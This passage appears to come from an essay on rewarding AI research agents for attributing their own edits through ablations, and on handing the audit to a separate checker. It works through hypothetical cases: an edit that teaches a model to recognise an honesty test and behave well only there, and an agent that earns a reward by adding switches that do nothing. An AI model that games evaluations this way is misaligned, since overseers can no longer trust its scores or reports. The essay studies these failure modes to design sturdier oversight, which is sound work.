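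Small effects are just as easy to misread. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) examines models that predict people's choices from their earlier choices and rewards. If a model's predictions hardly change without the reward information, a researcher might conclude that people paid little attention to rewards. But earlier choices already reflect the rewards that influenced them, so the model can predict almost as well from the choices alone. Similarly, an agent may correctly predict that removing an edit won't hurt performance, but wrongly conclude that the problem the edit was meant to fix never existed, when another edit had also fixed it.

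### When no score is trustworthy

All four designs assume that the score measures what the developer wants. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, finding such a score is often the hardest part. A developer can count correct answers to mathematics problems, but may have only a rough test of whether a model is honest.

Suppose an agent raises a model's score on an honesty test by 10 points with two edits. One makes the model more honest and adds 4 points, while the other trains it to recognise the test and answer carefully there, which adds 6. The agent runs the ablations correctly and reports 4 and 6. The edit that games the test passes the gate and gets the larger Shapley value, and the agent incurs no penalty for prediction errors. From correct attribution, the developer can learn how much each edit raised the score, but not whether a higher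 score means a more honest model.

The report would still be useful to a person. It shows that most of the gain came from the second edit, so a reviewer knows which code to read first. A second test that the agent has never seen could also help. If the second edit adds nothing there, the verifier can compute the effects on that test instead. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the new test too.

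Developers could also plant the fault themselves, as Sun and colleagues did. They might train a small model to lie about one topic, ask an agent to repair the model, and check the agent's attribution against direct tests of that topic. This would give a trustworthy score for an artificial fault. Natural faults may be more diffuse and harder to remove, so an agent that correctly attributes repairs of artificial faults could fail on natural ones. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* similarly concludes that tests on simulated people can expose a faulty method of inference but cannot confirm an explanation of how real people choose.

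### The case for a separate checker

A developer could avoid most of these problems by training the agent on outcomes alone and leaving ablations to someone else. Jain and Linares chose this arrangement. Their agent can search quickly and optimistically because nobody accepts its results until the audit is complete.

The main advantage is that this takes less compute, because a checker needs to examine only the final system. With ten edits, three seeds and day-long runs, that takes 792 GPU-hours, while two random removals for every proposal during training would add 1.2 million. The compute saved could be used for better ablations, with retuning, more seeds and removing some edits in pairs.

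A checker that plays no part in training is also harder to game, because the agent never learns which tricks the checker misses. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly discard agents that fail the audit and keep those that pass. Agents have not judged their own edits well so far, since the search agents that Zhou and colleagues tested did not distinguish useful edits from useless ones.

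*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that divide the work of proposing, testing and writing up research ideas. After choosing its best idea, the group runs an ablation study. A critic agent judges whether the method has been broken down cleanly into components, and the group revises the method if it has not. Nam's team report improvements on the methods of 86 out of 107 published papers, but this figure covers the whole system and does not show what the ablations contributed. AblateCell, built by Xia and colleagues, shows that an agent can also reproduce and ablate other researchers' code, at least for a few biology models.

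However, the checker has to work with whatever code the agent leaves behind. An agent trained only on the final score has no reason to keep its edits separate or to record which lines belong together. After several hundred rounds of editing, even a careful checker may not be able to remove one change without breaking others. A small reward for edits that a program can switch off individually would help, but an agent could earn it by adding switches that do nothing.

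An agent that isn't given the ablation results may also keep building on useless edits. Without any attribution reward, the checker can add the results to the record that the agent reads before its next search. The agent would then have the right attributions to work from, even if it could not have produced them itself. Lin's team corrected their predictor in this way, by giving it the outcomes of real runs without retraining it.
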